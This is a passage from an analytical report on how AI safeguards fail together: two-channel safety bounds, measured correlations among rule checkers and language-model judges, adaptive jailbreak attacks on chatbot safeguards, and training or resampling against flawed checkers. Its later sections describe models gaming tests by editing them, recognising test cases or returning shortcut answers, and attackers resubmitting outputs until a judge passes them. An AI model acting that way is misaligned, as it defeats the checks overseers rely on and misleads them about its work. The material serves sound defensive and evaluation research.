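Since either channel at Sizewell can shut down the reactor, a second channel also adds a source of needless shutdowns. Littlewood and Rushby treat needless shutdowns separately from failures to shut down, because a channel can be perfect in one respect and faulty in the other. For example, a gate that blocks every payment never misses a bad one, but it also blocks all the legitimate ones.

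The rate of needless shutdowns from B is at most the probability that B is faulty in this respect multiplied by the rate at which it would cause them if it were. Suppose B has a 1% chance of being faulty and, if faulty, would shut the reactor down needlessly once in ten years. That gives 0.001 needless shutdowns a year. With two demands a year and a system failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the system would fail to shut the reactor down when needed 0.00004 times a year. Needless shutdowns would be 25 times as frequent as these failures, so whether B is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of failure does.

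An AI agent behind a gate is closer to another arrangement that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, in which one channel does all the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm. If the working channel breaks a safety rule FA times a year, then

undetected violations per year ≤ M + FA × PB

where M is the rate of failures caused by parts that both channels share, such as sensors. An agent that proposes 20 limit-breaking payments a year, behind a gate with a 1% chance of being imperfect, would break the limit at most 0.2 times a year on average, plus M. Only the monitor can cause a false alarm. If false alarms are dangerous, the monitor therefore needs strong evidence that it won't raise them.

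On a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two of an Airbus A340's engines lost power because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever seemed healthier. The one it chose could not send its commands. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms, but it made the alarm depend on the system it was supposed to check.

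On an American Airlines A300 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument screens went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its specification, but a fast roll was a poor indicator of faulty data.

### Does the result carry over to AI?

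Channel A's failure probability is meaningful only for a particular mix of demands. Littlewood and Rushby accept estimates down to about 10⁻⁴ from random testing, provided the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and the testers can reliably recognise a wrong response. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes a similar assumption for a component that detects signs in images. It defines the failure probability as the long-run share of wrong responses to random images.

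This kind of estimate does not cover the chance that the next run will fail in a way that no test has yet revealed. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates an upper limit on the chance of such a new failure after each test. Developers can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough, and the limit will still be valid. But it holds only if the test tasks come from the same fixed distribution as the tasks in use, or if the two distributions differ in a known way.

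Attackers and new users change that distribution in ways nobody knows in advance. The rules that Yang tested had a miss rate more than eight times as high in one collection of actions as in the other two. If PA rises from 1% to 50%, with C at 10⁻⁵ and PB at 1%, the bound rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³. An assessor who knows nothing about A can set PA to 1, which gives a bound of C + PB, or about 1%. A simple gate with strong evidence behind it is therefore useful even when nobody can measure the AI component, but a bound far below 1% depends on that measurement.

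Finding a suitable channel B is harder. Yang's rules missed harmful actions in every collection, so their probability of imperfection is 1 and adding them does not lower the bound. A gate that relies on a language model to decide whether an email contains personal data is also unsuitable, because the model will sometimes be wrong. The result applies mainly to harms that a small program can detect from data it can read directly, such as the day's total.

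Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it never fails critically, but a proof of correctness shows only that the program meets its written specification. If the critical failure is paying twice for the same goods, the gate that accepts invoice 1047-A after 1047 is imperfect, even with a valid proof that it follows its rule. A proof is evidence for a low PB, but the assessor must also consider the specification, the connecting code and the tools.

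Researchers found bugs in all four of the verified projects described earlier, which is a reason not to set PB at 1% just because a proof exists. These findings can't be used to estimate PB for a small gate, because the programs are far more complex than Sizewell's hard-wired system and not every bug would count as a critical failure.

The proof's third step also assumes that a fault in B does not affect how often A fails. That is reasonable for a reactor, but an agent that adapts to its checker may find the fault and use it repeatedly. An assessor then can't multiply by PA and must use C + PB instead.

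## How correlated are the safeguards now placed around AI models?

Few pairs of AI safeguards include a checker that could plausibly be perfect, so a designer usually has to measure a pair's joint miss rate. Two studies from 2026 did this for whole stacks of safeguards. Yang gave the same agent actions to a set of fixed rules and four language-model judges, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a chatbot.

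### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang used 1,119 labeled actions, including commands and pieces of code. According to the labels, a safeguard should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for the other 180. Yang left those 180 out of the error counts. The rule layer was the set of 174 patterns described earlier. The four judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, and an OpenAI model.

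| Pair | Harmful actions each missed | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than Haiku, but the rules and Opus together missed only 1.3%, so choosing a partner for Opus by individual miss rate would have wrongly favored Haiku.

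A judge can also answer "review", which passes the action to a human. The table counts this as a catch, although the tested stack included no human. The OpenAI judge answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so it missed 8 if reviews count as catches and 55 if they count as misses. Counting reviews as catches also made this judge look less correlated with the others. Five conclusions reversed depending on this choice, so Yang reported every result both ways.

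With escalations counted as misses, the miss correlation φ between two judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43. The correlation between the rules and a judge ranged from −0.03 to 0.05.

### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

Yang converts these results into multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. If n independent layers each miss 10.5%, together they miss 0.105ⁿ. Haiku and Opus together miss 5.2%, and solving 0.105ⁿ = 0.052 gives an n of about 1.3.

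If the miss rates differ, their geometric mean replaces the common rate. For k layers with miss rates p₁ to pₖ and a joint miss rate J, the formula becomes

n = k × ln J / (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

For the rules and Opus, the logarithms of the two miss rates are −2.01 and −2.25, which sum to −4.26, and the logarithm of the joint miss rate is −4.38. So n is 2 × 4.38/4.26, or about 2.06. Independent layers always give n = k, and a higher value means the layers miss less together than independent layers would.

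The score is lowest when every layer misses everything that the best layer misses. This floor is 1 for two layers with equal miss rates, and it rises as the rates move apart. Yang also tried a second rule engine, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions. When it was paired with a judge, the floors were between 1.83 and 1.88, so these pairs would have scored close to independence even if their misses overlapped as much as possible. They actually scored between 1.91 and 1.97.

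With escalations counted as misses, the results were:

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and any one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

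All four judges together let through more harmful actions than the rules combined with any single judge. The last row is uncertain because it depends on only two joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from 2.14 to 3.81.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 431 of the harmful actions. Together, the DeepSeek and OpenAI judges were equivalent to 1.26 layers, about the same as two Claude models. The DeepSeek judge and the rules were equivalent to 1.83 layers.

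### Why better rules added nothing

The rules did worst on actions involving cloud services, so Yang tested an extra pack of rules for that area. The pack cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%. Almost all of the actions it newly caught were in the cloud collection, and each of the four judges already caught all of those. The number of actions that got past both the rules and a judge did not change.

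Suppose the payment company's rules and its language model each miss 100 of 1,000 bad payments, including 10 that both miss. The company adds a rule against payments of more than twice the invoiced amount. The new rule catches 20 payments that the old rules missed, but the model already caught all 20 because they were so obviously wrong. The rules now miss 80 bad payments, and the same 10 still get through. φ rises from 0 to about 0.02 because the rules miss fewer payments overall but still miss the 10 that the model misses.

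An upgrade can therefore improve a layer's test score and make it look more correlated with its partner without changing what gets through the stack. This result comes from a single rule pack with fewer than 20 new catches, so other upgrades may do better.

Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted how many more harmful actions each added layer would stop. Across the four groups, the original rules stopped 86 more and the fourth judge stopped 22. The rule engine that missed 85.7% on its own still stopped 9, and the cloud pack stopped none. These totals can count the same action up to four times, once for each group.

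### How far the result holds

A correlation near zero in a sample does not prove that two layers are independent. Yang tested for independence with the odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed by the odds that it misses one they caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang accepted anything between 0.5 and 2 as close enough. For three of the four pairs, the data could not have confirmed independence by this standard even if the estimated ratio had been exactly 1. For the fourth pair, the rules and Sonnet, the 90% interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35, which extends below the accepted range.

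All four pairs passed a looser test, which required only a φ below 0.30. The OpenAI judge and Sonnet also passed as a pair, despite an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang rejected the test. The measurements are consistent with either independence or a modest correlation.

An independent layer also helps little if it rarely catches anything. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in the cloud collection, so even if their misses were independent of a judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed. A stack of rules and a judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons on another collection of 344 harmful actions, but did better in only one of the 12 on the cloud collection.

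All three collections came from the project that built the rules, so Yang also tested 558 risky code snippets from RedCode, a test set made by another team. The rules missed 431 of them and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each, partly because Yang counted a warning as a miss. On a scale where 0 is the lowest score and 1 means the two checks fail independently, pairs of rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original data. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules still worked better than pairing it with another judge, but the advantage was much smaller than on the original data.

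The pattern was more stable when the judges changed. For half the test, the company's servers had answered some requests for one version of Opus with an older version, so Yang repeated the measurements with fixed versions. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions and wrongly blocked 4 of the 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions but wrongly blocked 76 harmless ones. The correlations between judges were still 0.34 to 0.58, and those between rules and judges were still close to zero.

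Nobody was trying to get past the stack in these tests. An attacker who knows both layers would look for the few actions that both miss, so the frequency of those actions in a fixed test set does not limit how often an attacker could find one.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that adapted to each safeguard. They protected Vicuna, an openly available language model, with the improbable-wording filter described earlier, a filter for unusual text, standing instructions that encourage refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a prompt. They also used a guard model trained to classify harmful prompts and answers, and two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

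The researchers used the attack to seek answers to 100 harmful requests, and ran it three times against each safeguard. Without any safeguard, it succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the altered copies reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

One can test whether two safeguards fail together by recording which requests the attack won against each and calculating the correlation. Leaving out the guard model, the 15 possible pairs had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed made the same calculation for repeated attacks on the unprotected model, and those correlations averaged 0.620. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not, by themselves, strong evidence of shared blind spots, since similar ones appeared with no safeguards in place.

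At a success rate of 74%, a φ of 0.620 means that two attacks on the unprotected model both succeed on about 67% of requests, compared with 55% if the attacks were independent. The attacks are correlated because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a φ above 0.620, by at most 0.026, and the three correlations between repeated attacks on the unprotected model ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that of repeated attacks without a safeguard.

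The guard model's correlations with the other six were between 0.014 and 0.110. These values are low more because it blocked nearly everything, which left hardly any misses to compare, than because its method was especially different.

The researchers then gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts, as would happen in a real stack. The wording filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so both passed on whatever the unprotected model answered. Their results therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the results of using no safeguard.

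Yang found that rules and language models missed different actions, while the text filters in this experiment seemed highly correlated with safeguards that work quite differently. The two results are easier to reconcile because a text filter that blocks none of the test prompts can't compensate for another layer's misses, however different its method.

It also explains why the product rule fails so badly here. Multiplying the attack's success rates against the six safeguards other than the guard model gives about 14%. Even without any safeguard, the attack fails on 26% of requests, and the product counts those failures six times. Counting the requests on which the attack beat each of the six safeguards separately gives an estimate of 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards assembled as one stack, the attack succeeded 57% of the time. The best of the six alone allowed 65%,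 so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger member.

A different kind of attack changed the ranking of the safeguards. It succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time instead of 3%, even though it tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. The correlation between repeated attacks fell to 0.296, but again no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that.

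### Two versions of the same study

Yang compares the correlations between judges with an earlier result in which all 15 measurable pairs of safeguards were positively correlated, with values from 0.30 to 0.75. That result comes from an August 2026 version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which had a different title, so it is not separate evidence from that study.

In the revised version, Alotaibi and Ahmed report a defect in the earlier one, which used the same sequence of random numbers for the attacks on different safeguards. If neither of two safeguards affected the search, both faced the same attack, and their results agreed because of how the test was run. The new version gives each attack its own random numbers and adds the comparison with repeated attacks on the unprotected model. All 15 correlations are still positive, but they are no longer evidence that the safeguards share blind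 spots.

The result for the assembled stack also reversed. In the August version, the attack never got past the six safeguards, although counting separate successes predicted that it would succeed on 19% of requests. In the revised version, it succeeded more often than predicted. This may be because the new attack starts from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model. A failed search can make a stack look stronger than it is. Yang's measurements of the judges don't depend on either version.

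### Models that give the same wrong answer

The correlation between judges fits a broader pattern found earlier in language models' answers to ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
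|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture, or were more accurate. In the HELM data, the regression by Kim and colleagues gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

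Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity between models that corrects for their accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. The measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across more than 100 openly available models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as capabilities improved, even between models from different developers.

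They also found that language-model judges favor models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues show how shared errors can produce such a bias when a judge uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both get the same 56 questions right, and they give the same wrong answer to 10 others. The judge marks all 66 of these answers as correct, so the weaker model gets 66 marks instead of 60. A model more accurate than the judge tends to lose marks, because the judge rejects right answers to questions it got wrong.

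Later work shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of legal knowledge, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

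These percentages can't be put into the formula for the joint miss rate. They measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while φ measures whether the models tend to be wrong on the same cases. When a safeguard can only allow or block, two wrong verdicts on the same action are always identical, so agreement among wrong verdicts is 100% even for independent safeguards. The question-answering studies make it plausible that judges share misconceptions, but only a test like Yang's shows how often they miss the same harmful action.

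Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all got the same 160 problems wrong, out of more than 12,000, and on some of these they all chose the same answer. If an answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Answer-key mistakes would make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve, so they could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. The link may not hold for every task, since Nogueira and colleagues found less overlap among the stronger models that wrote code.

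Correlated judgments can matter even when no single judgment is clearly wrong. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, and firms with perfect judgment would all reject them too. But if one model underrates an applicant, the others may not correct the mistake.

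### Hard cases or a shared weakness?

Two judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any safeguard to detect, or because the judges share a weakness, perhaps from similar training, that a different kind of safeguard would not have. A company could fix a shared weakness by replacing one judge with a rule checker, but that wouldn't help with actions that are hard for every kind of safeguard to detect.

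Counting misses can't separate the two explanations. Suppose two judges each miss 100 of 1,000 bad payments and miss 46 together, a φ of 0.4. Here are two ways this could happen:

- **Hard cases.** There are 217 difficult payments, and each judge has an independent 46% chance of missing any one of them. Neither ever misses an easy payment. Each judge misses about 100 on average, and both miss about 46.
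- **A shared weakness.** In 43 payments, a certain phrase always fools both judges. Each misses 6% of the other 957 independently. Each judge again misses about 100, and both again miss about 46.

A third safeguard might help distinguish a weakness shared by the pair from actions that are difficult to catch. Yang used the other layers this way, counting a harmful action as difficult if many layers outside the pair missed it. One can then calculate how many of the pair's excess joint misses would remain among equally difficult actions. But if the third safeguard is another language model, the same phrase may fool it too, so the 43 payments will look difficult for every safeguard. If it is a rule checker, it has its own hard cases and may easily catch payments that are difficult for language models, which would make their difficulty look like a shared weakness.

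Yang's estimates changed in this way. When escalations counted as misses, difficulty, measured using the other two judges, explained 61.8% of the excess joint misses between judges. Adding the rules to the measure lowered this to 48.1%. When escalations counted as catches, the figures were 53.9% and 31.8%. The data do not show which figure is right.

The theory of difficulty has the same ambiguity because it defines a case's difficulty relative to a particular group of safeguards. If the group contains only language models, a payment containing a phrase that fools all of them is hard by definition. If the group also includes rule checkers, the phrase counts as a weakness of the language models.

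Testing for a particular weakness avoids this problem, but someone has to think of the weakness first. Yang suspected that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, might fool several judges at once. But for actions of similar difficulty, two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised command than to both miss an ordinary one. In the narrower version of this test, no pair of judges both missed more than three disguised commands, so that version can rule out only a strong effect.

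Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, or 83% when estimated with a statistical model. Because the measure involves no safeguards, it can't count a weakness they share with one another as difficulty. But all the safeguards surround the same model, and a weakness in that model may both make a request easier to get answered and mislead the probes. The measure would count that effect as difficulty.

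The share was 48% with the other kind of attack and 34% when the researchers repeated the original attack on Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily. They had expected the safeguards' failures to be less correlated around a better-protected model if the safeguards fail together because they surround the same weakly protected one. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.285. But the correlation between repeated attacks on the unprotected model fell by a similar amount, from 0.620 to 0.304, and the part left after allowing for difficulty hardly changed, at 0.171 and 0.187. The attack also succeeded on only about 15% of requests, too few to measure the correlations precisely. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that settling the question would require changing the underlying model while keeping the safeguards fixed. Their experiment did not do this because they had to retrain the probes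 for Llama 2.

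## What happens when a system searches for outputs that pass?

Yang measured miss rates on a fixed set of actions that nobody had chosen for getting past a safeguard. But many AI systems generate answers until one passes a check, or are trained to produce more of whatever passes. Attackers also keep whatever gets through. The miss rate on ordinary outputs does not apply to outputs selected in these ways.

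### Trying again until something passes

Suppose the invoice company asks a language model to write small programs for its accounts department and runs the same tests on every attempt. The tests accept all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. On one task, 20% of attempts are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests accept 200 correct programs and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 16.7% of the accepted programs are wrong. On a harder task, only 1% of attempts are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests accept 10 correct programs and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted programs are wrong, although the miss rate is still 5%.

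If the company uses the first program that passes, more attempts make it more likely to get one, but they don't change these shares:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Attempts allowed | Company gets a correct program | Company gets a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| 20% | 5 | 62% | 12% | 25% |
| 20% | 20 | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
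| 1% | 20 | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. After N independent attempts at one task, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one answer has passed, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore can't raise the result above the first factor, which is 83% (0.2/0.24) for the first task and 17% (0.01/0.0595) for the second.

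When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the company has 100 tasks, half like the first and half like the second. About 30% of the accepted programs are wrong with one attempt per task, and about 50% are wrong with up to 100 attempts per task. The easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where most passing programs are wrong.

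Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the accepted solutions on problems that took no more than two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models that did the same rechecking found far fewer errors.

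Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this reasoning to challenge the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. They used the original tests from two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, then ran much larger test suites to see which accepted programs were correct. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

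Stroebl and colleagues also counted the cost of wrong programs. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose a wrong program costs the company as much as a correct one is worth. The best limit is then seven attempts per task, even if attempts are free, because an eighth does more harm on the remaining hard tasks than good on the remaining easy ones. When they set the cost of a wrong program at four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they examined, and at a high enough cost it was zero.

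### A better model can raise the miss rate

Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their wrong programs that the tests accepted. A plausible reason is that strong models make subtle mistakes, while weak models often write programs that fail at once.

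This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more wrong programs that pass, because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With Iyengar's miss rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The stronger model is still the better choice, but a company that measured its tests' miss rate on the old model has to measure it again on the new one.

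Adjusting the pass mark can help when a checker gives a score, but tests that return only pass or fail have no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker version of the model Llama using 19 scoring models. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger version's wrong answers than of the weaker version's. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to nine.

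Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help either. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. On a set of science questions, though, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers.

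### How many wrong programs do real tests accept?

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which AI agents repair reported faults in real software, and a repair counts if it passes the project's own tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that repairs can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 176 wrong repairs that had counted as passes in one version of the benchmark and 169 in another.

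In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote plausible but incorrect repairs and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about one in five repairs that had previously passed. The leading agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Stricter tests can also be wrong, so these corrections may be too large. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed a much larger set, and confirmed that about 48% of the programs contained errors.

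### Training a model against its checker

Many current models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many tasks, a program checks each attempt, and training makes accepted answers more likely.

Suppose training raises the chance of every passing program by the same factor until the model writes only passing programs. On the easier of the company's two tasks, the share of wrong programs falls from 80% to 16.7%, the same share as in resampling. But the tests accept every wrong program the model still writes, so their miss rate on this model is 100%, up from 5% before training.

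Zhang's main experiment fits this simple picture. It trained small models on 250 MBPP tasks, using rewards from either the original tests, about three per task, or the larger set, about 105 per task. The weaker original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow during training. The untrained models had already produced the same wrong programs. On new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The largest model was tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, so the result doesn't show that larger models would behave the same way.

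Training can also favour wrong answers over correct ones. A model uses the same internal settings for every task, so a wrong answer that passes on many tasks earns reward on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the checker's false-acceptance rate fixed and varied how many tasks accepted the same wrong answer. The model exploited the checker more as that number rose. The effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model, which supports the explanation that shared settings cause it. Two checkers with the same false-acceptance rate can therefore harm training by very different amounts.

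*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies such a shortcut in a logic puzzle. The model receives descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule that explains which ones travel east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker applies the rule to the listed trains. Some models returned only the names of the eastbound trains, and the checker accepted the list. Helff and colleagues added a second check that renames all the trains and cars, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

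GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. Models without this kind of training produced none, although they also differed in other ways. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence by training two identical models with different checkers. The model trained with the simple checker learned the shortcut partway through and used it more and more, while the one trained with the renaming checker hardly used it.

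That stronger checker closed one known gap in a narrow kind of puzzle. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models graded answers against lists of criteria, and a stronger grader reduced the problem but did not remove it. When a weak grader was used in training on medical questions, a panel of stronger models at first rejected about 39% of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. That share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training.

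The true score can fall while the reward rises. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that this happened to a language model trained against a fixed, flawed checker, and that corrections based on audits reversed the trend. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks where an exact checker gave the true score of every answer. Training with a checker that accepted too much lowered the true score in every repeated run, though not always significantly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes that developers run the search themselves before training, by feeding a checker many generated inputs and looking for wrong ones that it accepts.

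### When the only way to pass is to break the specification

Ordinary tests can't show how often a model writes code to pass the tests rather than do the task, because a correct program also passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring a program that identifies prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the written task and to stop and report any faulty test. Any pass therefore meant that the model had violated the written task.

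On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9% of the time. These rates come from 2025 models on tasks where honest work always fails, so they don't show how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could solve.

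Some models edited the tests, which were not protected from tampering. Others wrote programs that recognised the test cases. Making the tests read-only stops only the editing. Hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on a set of short problems with contradictory tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to end the task and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%, which is consistent with failed attempts pushing a model towards whatever passes.

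### An attacker needs only one case

A human attacker also searches for actions that pass, and can reuse any that work. Yang's rules and four judges together let through only two of 560 harmful actions, but an attacker who knows one of those two and can repeat it will get through every time until someone fixes the gap.

Someone trying to get past the company's checks has to find a case that every layer misses, and the difficulty of finding one protects the company. If no such case exists, no search can succeed, but finding none in a test set doesn't prove that.

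Layers that vary from run to run have the opposite weakness, because an attacker can resubmit the same output until it passes. If a language-model judge has a 10% chance of missing a particular bad payment on each independent run, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Rerunning the judge helps the company only if it sets the number of runs and requires all of them to approve.

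How the company responds to blocked attempts can matter as much as the miss rate. Suppose an attacker submits bad payments at random, 0.1% of them pass, and each blocked one has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker. The chance of success before exposure is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01)

or about 9%. If staff investigate more blocked payments and the chance of exposure rises to 10%, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1%. A skilled attacker would do better than random guessing, so these figures are only a starting point.

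### The step that adaptation breaks

Search also invalidates a step in the proof for a complex channel A and a possibly perfect channel B. That step assumes that an imperfection in B does not affect whether A fails. Littlewood and Rushby note that the reverse must also hold, so a failure of A must not make a fault in B more likely.

Now suppose the payment agent was trained with the daily-limit gate in place and rewarded for every payment that went through. There is a 1% chance that the gate has a fault. If the gate has no fault, the agent learns to respect the limit and tries to exceed it on only 0.1% of days. If the gate has a fault, the agent learns to exploit it and tries to exceed the limit on 50% of days.

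The agent tries to break the limit on about 0.6% of days, averaged over working and faulty gates. If attempts and faults were independent, the chance that the company exceeds its limit on a given day would be 0.6% × 1%, or 0.006%. But attempts are now more common when the gate is faulty, so the chance is as high as 1% × 50%, or 0.5%, which is about 83 times as high. Observing an attempt also raises the probability that the gate is faulty from 1% to about 83%.

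That leaves the assessor with the weaker bound C + PB, which the agent's good record does not lower. The assessor could use the record again if the developers had finished the agent before anyone built the gate and the agent could not learn from what the gate blocked.

### What a search cannot get past

A sound checker accepts no wrong answers, so a equals s in Iyengar's formula, and more attempts only raise the chance of getting a correct answer. If 1% of attempts are correct, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their limit. They add that false rejections matter less here, because one can keep generating answers until a correct one passes.

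If a checker correctly enforces its specification, training against it or attacking it cannot produce an accepted answer that violates the specification, but can find answers that satisfy the specification and defeat its purpose. An agent rewarded for completed payments has a reason to discover that the gate accepts invoice 1047-A after 1047, while an agent without that reward would discover this only by accident.

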